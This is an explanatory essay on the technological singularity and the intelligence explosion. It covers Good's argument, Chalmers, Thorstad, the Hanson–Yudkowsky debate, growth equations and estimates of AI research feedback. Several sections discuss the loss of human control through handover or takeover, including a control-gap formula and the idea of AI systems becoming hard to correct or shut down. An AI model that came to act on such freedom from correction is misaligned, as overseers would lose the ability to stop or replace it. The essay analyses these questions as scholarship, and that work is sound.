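# Letting AI develop freely: the singularity and the uncertainty of handing over control

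## What the singularity means and what it would be to let AI develop freely

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people drive technical change beyond human control or foresight. In one version, governments set no binding limits on artificial intelligence (AI), and each generation of AI systems helps build a better one, faster each time. The systems combine their abilities, copy themselves onto more computers, and come to control the factories and machines that produce more hardware. Eventually people can neither steer nor foresee what follows. Nobody has seen this happen, and people have used the word "singularity" for such different claims that two people who agree it is coming may expect different things.

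### The word and its three meanings

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own, but it is Ulam's summary, without a date, an argument or any mention of intelligent machines. Von Neumann had sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission and chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles, so a reader in 1958 might well have thought of bombs first.

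In mathematics, a function comes arbitrarily close to every value near an essential singularity, so it has no limit there, whereas at some other singularities it goes to infinity. Ulam does not say whether he meant the phrase technically. If he did, the thought concerned unpredictability more than speed. He also remarked that von Neumann foresaw political events by "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Before the Second World War this worked well for von Neumann, but after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

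Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" in the 1980s and 1990s and tied it to minds smarter than human ones. By 2007 the word had several meanings, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were mixing them up. He separated three schools of thought and gave each a cautious claim and a strong one.

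"Accelerating change" is the view that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong form holds that change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict the date AI will arrive. The "event horizon", Vinge's idea, is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a technology that improves on them would bring a future different in kind. Its strong form holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart. The "intelligence explosion", which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, is the idea that smarter minds use their intelligence to make still smarter minds. In Yudkowsky's strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear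 chain reaction, and the process runs far beyond the human level before it meets physical limits.

Each of these can be true while the other two are false. If better tools keep speeding up invention for a century but no machine ever becomes smarter than a person, change accelerates without a horizon or an explosion. If invention slows down but engineers still build one mind far above the human level, and that mind finds its own design too hard to improve, nobody could foresee what it would think of, but there would be no explosion. An explosion could also begin after a long stagnation, and people might still predict its broad outcome if they knew the new minds' goals and physical limits.

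The cautious claims support one another, as Yudkowsky observed, but the strong ones conflict. Extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, means predicting what on Vinge's view nobody can predict. It also assumes that progress will keep its human pace, while on the explosion view it will speed up to the pace of transistors. People still confuse these claims. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that the world was now in the singularity and described it as "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. His description fits accelerating change and doesn't commit him to an intelligence explosion or to a horizon beyond which prediction fails.

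### Kurzweil's version

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and the best-known forecaster of the singularity, belongs to the school of accelerating change. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) begins with biological evolution, in which each stage supplies better means for the next. DNA recorded earlier trials, a toolmaking species continued the process outside biology, and each generation of tools helped make the next. Success also attracts money, which accelerates the process further. Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Five successive technologies sustained the trend, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

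He then moves from computing to technology as a whole. He holds that its rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate in 2000. This assumes that the first decade runs at twice that rate, the second at four times, and so on up to the tenth at 1,024 times. Ten years at each rate add up to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. The same calculation run backwards gives the whole twentieth century about 20 years of progress at the rate in 2000.

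He argues that people miss this because a short piece of an exponential looks like a straight line. He illustrates it with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Halfway across the board, the emperor owes about four billion grains, the yield of one large field. The full board takes 18 million trillion. Computing power doubled slightly more than 32 times between the Second World War and 2001, which put it about halfway across the board.

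Kurzweil told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that he had predicted in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would do anything a human can do, the level that many now call artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. When his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* came out in 2024, TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* reported that he still expected the singularity around 2045. Between the two dates, according to an account of the book on the legal site JD Supra, he foresees a "sudden explosion of knowledge" once AI matches the best experts in every field. On Yudkowsky's strong thesis, the wait would be far shorter than Kurzweil's sixteen years.

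Kurzweil is little troubled by the loss of control because he expects people to merge with the machines. He wrote in 2001 that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that the hand people think they have on the plug is an illusion. But he expected the resulting intelligence to still represent human civilisation, since people would have become part of it. He also expected the superhuman minds to attend to the wishes of those who declined enhancement, using a trivial part of their powers. If machines pull ahead and people do not merge with them, Kurzweil's reason for comfort is gone, and the same progress leads to the scenario of lost control.

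The main objection is to reading history as one exponential curve. Things that grow usually follow an S-curve, starting slowly, rising rapidly and then levelling off. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so a forecaster cannot tell the two apart from early data. The physicist Theodore Modis pressed this point against Kurzweil, who accepts it for any single technique. Kurzweil (2020), in *Celebrating*, a set of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the long exponential as a series of S-curves, each beginning as the one before it flattens. The economist John Quiggin, in a 2005 review that he reissued as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), takes Moore's law to be the key to the whole case. Kurzweil can answer that he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest and relied on a successor. Still, four timely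 changes of technique in computing do not guarantee a fifth, and they are weak evidence about anything other than computing. Human spaceflight, for example, went from the first orbit to the Moon in eight years, but after the Moon landings ended, nobody travelled beyond Earth orbit for half a century.

"Progress" also has no unit in which to measure its doubling, unlike computing per dollar, and whoever draws the curve chooses which inventions to include.

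### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

*Machines of Loving Grace* explains the name "singularity" by a mathematical function that breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and then describes Kurzweil's trend as exponential. These descriptions are inconsistent, because an exponential never breaks down. It grows by the same factor in every equal period and has a finite value at every date. For example, a quantity that doubles each year is about a thousand times its original size after ten years and about a million times after twenty.

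By contrast, a hyperbolic curve such as 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T a fixed later date, grows past any finite number as t approaches T, because the denominator shrinks to zero. Its growth rate rises with its value, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The table compares an exponential with a hyperbola whose T is year 10, both scaled to start at 1.

| Year | Exponential, doubling every two years | Hyperbolic, 10/(10 − t) |
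|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | 5 |
| 9 | 22.6 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 30.9 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 31.9 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 32 | no value |

The exponential is ahead for most of the decade. The hyperbola takes five years to double the first time, two and a half the second, and one and a quarter the third. There are infinitely many of these intervals, but they add up to exactly ten years. In year 11 the formula gives −10, which is meaningless for a population or a stock of inventions.

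Kurzweil grants that growth rates stay finite and that the break in history is only how the curve looks to people with today's abilities. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, reads him as committed to something steeper, with one doubling in 14 years, the next in 7 and so on, and finds that this soon leads to absurdity. Bess is right about that consequence, because the intervals add up to 28 years, and infinitely many doublings in that time would produce a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

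In 1960 the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over some two thousand years. They held that people can outgrow the ordinary exponential pattern because they communicate and cooperate, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) recounts. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) calls the curve exponential, but an exponential never reaches infinity on a particular date. In the 1970s and 1980s the equation's forecasts were closer than those of many demographers, and the actual population fell behind them only from about 1993. Yet the growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News cites.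 The population totals hardly showed this for three decades. A curve fitted to the progress of AI could likewise keep matching the data long after the acceleration behind it had stopped.

Von Foerster's date marked the limit of his model, according to Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026). He did not expect the population to become infinite. Actual growth slowed because people moved to cities, stayed longer at school and had fewer children.

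Any real process would likewise hit limits before its formula reached infinity. AI research needs chips, electricity and time for experiments, all of which are finite. The date T at which the formula reaches infinity is therefore at most a date by which the law of growth must have stopped holding. These limits only partly weaken the idea of a singularity, because people could lose control of AI before its growth levelled off. That could happen at twice the human level or at a million times that level, and the formula can't be used to determine which.

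### Free development, handover and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, so an unbeatable chess program does not qualify. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more with the next. If this becomes strong enough to fit years of AI progress into months or less, the result is an intelligence explosion. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the explosion, and the singularity as the supposed end state. They also distinguish weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks by a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, in which the method improves as well. In their judgement, no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind, and most loops in which a language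 model improves itself stop gaining early.

Some of the main experiments behind that judgement, from 2023 and 2024, tested models that had to assess their own work. Recursive self-improvement can involve a whole laboratory in which AI systems write code and run experiments while people check the results, as well as a single program that rewrites itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds feedback loops through better chip technology and the production of more chips.

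Free development is AI development without binding rules on capability, autonomy or pace. Competition and the cost of chips and power stations still limit it, and a company may choose to hold back. Free development is a policy, or the absence of one, while the singularity is an event that might or might not follow. AI could develop freely for decades and level off, and a runaway process could also start in a regulated industry whose rules had gaps.

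Control can pass to AI systems with or without people's consent. In a handover, people choose to give decisions to AI systems, all at once or gradually, as when a bank lets software approve its loans. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive power against the will of the people responsible for them. The moral difference is clear, but the practical difference is less so because a handover can go too far to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a usable test. Delegation need not disempower anyone as long as people keep effective decision rights, a way to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent when people have no realistic way to regain control.

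The word "powerful" combines four properties of an AI system. Skill is how well the system performs its tasks, and autonomy is how far it acts without anyone's approval. Its resources are the computers, money, machines and network access it controls, and its freedom from correction is how hard it would be for people to stop, alter or replace it. A system can have some of these without the others. A chess engine can beat any human but does nothing until someone starts a game. A computer worm acts alone, and its author may be unable to stop it, even though it can do only one thing. A trading program may move millions of dollars, but it stops as soon as a clerk switches it off. A takeover would require a good deal of all four properties, but a mediocre system that nobody dares to switch off would be enough for a harmful handover.

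Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem of control as a difference, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI is what AI systems can bring about at time t, and C_control is what people and institutions can do to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither term has an agreed unit, so nobody can compute G, but the formula is a reminder to consider how fast each term grows. The gap widens when the first term grows faster than the second, but whether it is widening doesn't determine whether it is safe.

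## Good's intelligence explosion: the argument and the equations

The case for a runaway process goes back to a short passage by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most later writers date the paper to 1965. His argument has six steps, the fourth of which he left unstated:

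1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine could in turn design a still better one.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
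6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that step 4 is implicit in Good's text. Step 3 is reasonable, since people designed the first machine and a better designer with the same tools ought to improve on their work. But step 5 does not follow from step 4. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. Good's argument therefore needs a premise about the size of the steps. It also needs one about how long each step takes, because a 10% improvement every twenty years would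 not be an explosion.

An earlier version of the argument gave some reason to expect large steps. Good (1962) guessed that once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, a small percentage increase in cost would reach "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it for a larger and more economical design. The idea is that an ordinary brain and a brilliant one differ little in materials, so a machine equivalent to the brilliant one should cost little more to build. This may be right within the human range, but we can't infer from it how much it would cost to go beyond that range.

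Discussions of the singularity rarely leave out Good's argument, as Gizmodo noted, but some quotations of it omit the proviso in step 6. The collection of his sayings at organism.earth, for example, ends the sentence just before it. The proviso makes Good's conclusion conditional, and he sounds like an enthusiast when it is left out. The condition is odd, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and they could rely on its advice only if it were already on their side. The proviso also applies only to step 6, so if the argument is sound, the explosion happens whether or not the machine is docile.

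Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument is about what would happen once such a machine existed, so the failed forecast doesn't affect it.

### Chalmers's version and its defeaters

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) split the argument into premises so that a critic could say exactly which one was wrong. He used "AI" for machines at the human level, "AI+" for those above the level of the cleverest human, and "AI++" for those as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each premise holds "absent defeaters", meaning as long as nothing prevents the development. "Before long" could mean within centuries and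 "soon after" within decades, so the argument could hold even if the change from one year to the next were too small to notice.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a piece for the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published definitions answer only part of this complaint, since nobody knows how to measure the distance from a mouse to a human on a scale that extends beyond humans. Chalmers also qualifies his prediction with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater prevents people or machines from using a capacity they have, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The qualification doesn't excuse every way the prediction could fail. If improvement simply became too hard, the second or third premise would be false.

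He supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can keep improving. Programming and machine learning are extendible because engineers can add computing power or refine the procedure. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot adjust it to produce cleverer children each time. Prinz (2013), a critic, also treats extendibility as the central step from AI to AI+.

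Chalmers based the third premise on his "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can always design one that is 10% more intelligent again, intelligence grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation and passes ten times the starting level after 25 generations, so Good's shrinking steps cannot occur. Chalmers supported the thesis by observing that small differences in design ability among people, such as that between Turing and an average person, seem to make large differences to what they design. He also replied to the worry that intelligence is not one quantity, saying it would be enough if some capacity amplified itself in this way and the abilities people care about rose with it.

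Chalmers considered the proportionality thesis the most promising place to attack the argument, and in his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it. He expected the main obstacles to be motivation rather than capacity. People might be able to build AI++ but decide against it, or stop others from building it. Letting AI develop freely removes much of that obstacle. For someone who accepts Chalmers's premises, binding rules on AI are among the few things that could prevent AI++.

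### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad attacked the growth premise directly in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He considers the version of the hypothesis in which the general intelligence of artificial agents would grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and this acceleration would cause a discontinuity in human history.

One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries early, so later ones take more effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Moore's law looked steady for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. A self-improving machine would face the same problem, and its research ability would have to improve faster than research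 became harder.

Thorstad also objects that a process with several necessary parts can improve only as fast as the part that is hardest to improve. Suppose training an AI system takes two procedures of equal cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that procedure became free, the total cost would only halve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other part as well.

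His evidence that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs is less convincing. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that nobody thinks computers became that much more intelligent. It also cites a study in which exponential hardware gains brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which Ord points out is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. Chess programs that gain 100 Elo points a year are improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither scale is more correct than the other.

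Thorstad finally asks what positive evidence supports the premise. The comparison between Turing and an average person concerns people at one moment who shared the same stock of knowledge, so it doesn't show that the relation would hold over many generations of machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had offered another argument, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort applied to improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. An explosion then follows if resistance doesn't rise much as the system improves, which Thorstad doubts. He asks for strong evidence because the claim is extraordinary. This seems fair if the claim is that an explosion will happen, though showing that one might happen takes less evidence.

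### One project or a whole economy

Robin Hanson, an economist, accepts that machines could make growth much faster, and has suggested that the whole economy might come to double in months or even weeks. But he disputes the idea that a single project would far outpace everyone else. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange, with "foom" standing for the sound of one AI system taking off.

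Hanson thinks ability comes mostly from a large stock of specific knowledge and tools, and that few advances come from one deep insight. Every firm buys some of its tools, such as chips, software and data, from others and sells what it makes, so one firm's improvement soon helps its competitors. Farming and industry each raised the world economy's growth rate, and both times the gains spread over many people. An AI project that cut itself off from trade would have to reproduce the work of the rest of the economy and would probably fall behind.

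Yudkowsky replied that an AI which redesigns its own thinking differs from a firm that buys a better tool. The AI can immediately use each improvement to search for more, without any trade, and the project can copy the improvement to every machine it owns. He also appealed to human evolution. Modern human brains are only a few times larger than those of the ancestors we share with chimpanzees, and selection did not need vastly more time for the later steps than for the earlier ones. Yet humans developed science and cities, which chimpanzees do not have even in part. He argued that if blind selection met no barrier there, designers need not meet one soon after the human level.

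The evolutionary evidence is thin. It comes from one lineage, in which hands, language and social life changed along with the brain. It is also biased, as Yudkowsky himself discusses, because only a lineage in which the process worked could produce anyone to observe it. Hanson's historical evidence is also thin, because it uses only two great changes in the growth rate to predict a third. Later AI development partly fits both views. A handful of companies have the most capable systems, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but competitors have kept up with one another and the systems need suppliers all over the world, which fits Hanson's. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford goes further in Hanson's direction. It describes recursive improvement across many separate AI services, including services that develop new services, with no need for a single self-improving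 agent.

These disagreements depend on two quantities. The first is how much one round of improvement speeds up the next, compared with how much harder the next has become. The second is how much of the gain stays inside the project that made it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about the second, which affects who would hold power after an explosion. The first determines whether there is an explosion at all, and economists have an equation for it.

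### The growth equation

The equation comes from Charles Jones, who wrote it in 1995 to describe invention in a whole economy. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = k · A^(1−b) · R^l

Here A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a given level of ability needs half as much computation. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent b measures how fast ideas become harder to find, and l measures the gain from adding researchers who work in parallel. If l were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice the progress. It is usually less than 1 because people duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way.

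Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k · R^l / A^b. If the number of researchers is fixed, this rate falls as A rises. This is Thorstad's first objection in mathematical form, and it also describes most of industrial history, in which steady progress has required ever more research.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(l−b). If l is larger than b, each improvement adds more than enough research effort to offset the rising difficulty, and progress accelerates. If b is larger, progress slows down. Economists usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = l/b.

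Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(l−b), so the next doubling takes 1/2^(l−b) times as long as the last. The table starts from an assumed first doubling time of 12 months.

| l − b | First three doublings (months) | A is 32 times larger after | A is 1,024 times larger after | The series ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 34 months | 40 months | 41 months |
| 0.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4 | 52 months | 90 months | 179 months |
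| 0 | 12, 12, 12 | 60 months | 120 months | never |
| −0.5 | 12, 17, 24 | 135 months | 898 months | never |

With l − b = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 of the time of the last, and infinitely many doublings add up to 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. The curve is again a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date, an impossible result. With l − b = 0.1 the curve is also a hyperbola, but for the first five years an observer could hardly tell it from an exponential.

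The ratio r shows whether progress accelerates but not how fast, so the same estimate of r is compatible with very different timelines. If l = 1 and b = 0.5, then r = 2 and the series ends after 41 months. If l = 0.2 and b = 0.1, r is still 2, but the series ends after 179 months.

Ord instead uses r for the total exponent of A, 1 + l − b. Its threshold is also 1, so the same cases accelerate under both conventions. He adds that the equation is about efficiency, with the AI researchers becoming more numerous or faster, but not cleverer. He calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence.

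### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe l and b directly, but their ratio, r, can be estimated from past data. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, growing research effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty. Then l times the growth rate of R equals b times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R.

Cunningham and colleagues collected growth figures for both efficiency and effort. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from text, tripled every year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues put the pretraining gain lower, at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for large ones. For the whole process of making a model, a group led by Parker Whitfill estimated a gain of 3.5 times a year, and Ho's 2026 estimate is ten times a year. As for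 effort, the staff of the leading companies grew two to three times a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3 times. Cunningham and colleagues settle on a tripling for both efficiency and effort. Growth rates here are logarithms, so r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

That value is on the border between acceleration and fading, and it is very uncertain in both directions. If research effort triples each year, the estimates of efficiency growth put r between about 0.4 (Gundlach's small models) and about 2.1 (Ho's latest figure). If effort only doubled while efficiency tripled, r would be about 1.6. Companies have also begun to use much more computing power for AI systems that help with research, and counting that as effort would lower r. It is therefore unknown whether r is above or below 1, and a modest error in either growth rate could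 change the answer.

### The dispute over scarce computing power

A more specific objection is that R may not grow in proportion to A, because AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research and development computing for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

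How much this slows progress depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists often combine two inputs in a formula such as R = (⅓·L^p + ⅔·E^p)^(1/p), where L is research labour, E is computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. The weight of one third for labour here follows an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If p is below zero, there is a ceiling on R however large L becomes:

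| p | Highest R with unlimited labour and fixed experiments |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 times the start |
| −0.5 | 2.25 times |
| −0.2 | 7.6 times |
| 0 | no ceiling, but 1,000 times the labour gives only 10 times the effort |

A small change in p thus separates a brief spurt from a large acceleration.

In 2025 researchers at Forethought, among them Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argued that better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, with no increase in chips. They replied that a fixed number of chips need not limit progress as much as critics claim, because good researchers get more out of each experiment. They choose better experiments, run them on smaller models, catch errors early and stop failing runs sooner. Experiments also need less compute as software becomes more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. On this view E grows along with A, and the feedback loop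 does not weaken.

The weakness of this reply is that it depends on how large the experiments must be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, greater efficiency lets them run more and more tests. If they need tests close to the size of the best current model, each test takes more computing power as the models grow. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this question using data from four AI companies. When they measured computing power itself, labour and computing seemed easy to substitute for each other. When they instead counted the number of experiments possible at the scale of the latest models, the two seemed to be complements, so that more of one was of little use without the other. Anson Ho and Whitfill then argued, in a 2025 Epoch AI essay, that the debate needs experiments. A company could, for instance, randomly give teams different amounts of staff and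 computing power and see which made more progress. That would be expensive, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives, such as asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Gundlach's results partly support the sceptics. If algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might discover methods they cannot yet use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability and T is computing power for training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises C from 100 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until new chips increase T.

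Work that has to happen in sequence can also cause delay. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could postpone a singularity even after AI has automated research. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk simulated a related problem with an artificial researcher that picks the best available hypothesis with a probability representing its intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. Every test takes the same time regardless of the researcher's intelligence. A researcher that always picks the best hypothesis can therefore be at most ten times as fast as one with an intelligence of 0.1, however many useless hypotheses there are. When each test took 100 times as long, as tests in the physical world might,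 the perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 when tests were quick.

Luuk's ceiling follows largely from his assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test or replace several tests with one. He recognises that the model is more relevant to drugs and materials than to software, because digital tests run quickly. The model doesn't rule out fast progress in AI software followed by slow progress in what that software is meant to invent.

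### How long each generation takes

Ord's August 2026 paper raises a difficulty that applies even if r is above 1 and chips are plentiful. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain in efficiency immediately produced another. Real AI systems improve in steps, because engineers or AI systems have to design, train and test each model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

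If each generation takes the same amount of time, no singularity is possible, because only finitely many improvements, each of finite size, can occur before any given date. The continuous rule dA/dt = A² reaches infinity at a fixed date, but the stepwise rule "add A² at each generation" gives only doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Ord proves that a stepwise process reaches infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite period and the total improvement has no upper bound. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition because they add up to two years, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit.

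The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of the fast kind in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers and keep doubling the speed of those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and the whole series ends after four years. But training a model or building a chip factory always takes some time. Ord expects generation times to fall towards some minimum and stay there.

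The first row of the table above shows the effect. Suppose each doubling of efficiency requires a new generation of models, and each generation takes at least three months. The doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months as before, then three months each. At month 41, when A would become infinite under the formula, it would instead be about 170 times its starting value and doubling every three months. There is no longer a singularity, but the pace would alarm anyone supervising the systems.

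Ord sketches a likely course in four phases. First, human research drives exponential growth. Second, the growth rate climbs as AI takes over more of the work. Third, the rate settles at a high level set by the shortest possible generation time. Finally, growth levels off at some limit of hardware, data or method. Only the second phase is faster than exponential. Ord doubts that this makes recursive self-improvement safe. Even without an explosion, a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of research into each year, and rules and safety research would have to keep up.

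His analysis also shows a limit to what measurements can establish, because whether a curve has a singularity depends on its whole course, and data cover only part of it. If growth per month rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, progress is faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued. Data from a few years can make an explosion seem more or less likely, but they cannot confirm it or rule it out.

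### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

The model so far assumes that AI does all the research. In 2026 people still did much of it, and in September of that year Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the loop was when people and AI shared the work. They looked for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the companies added no more staff or chips. This requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1. The first is r. The second is how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable, and the third is how much more capable they become when software efficiency rises.

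They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many standard tests into one score per model. Judging from past models, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score, which makes the third number 6.5. With r at 1, the second number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its Claude Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

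The economists use a rough estimate of the actual effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was not clearly above zero. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A factor of four over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56. A 1% gain in efficiency would lead to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, until the feedback dies out with a total gain of about 2.3%.

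The 9% is probably too high, because it comes from engineers' opinions of their own work and labour is only part of research effort. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4% per point. The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. The table gives the threshold for each estimate of how fast software efficiency grows, assuming that research effort triples every year.

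| Growth of software efficiency per year | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Gundlach, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (Gundlach, large models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (Ho and co-authors) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (Whitfill's group) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (Ho's 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

On the last row, the engineers' 9% would already be enough for feedback to sustain itself, while on the first it would have to rise more than fourfold. Feedback is therefore probably too weak to sustain itself, but the data are poor, and Cunningham and colleagues present their calculation as back-of-the-envelope. They also think the effect per point is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Because the figure is an average over almost two years, the value at the end of the period may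 be higher, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

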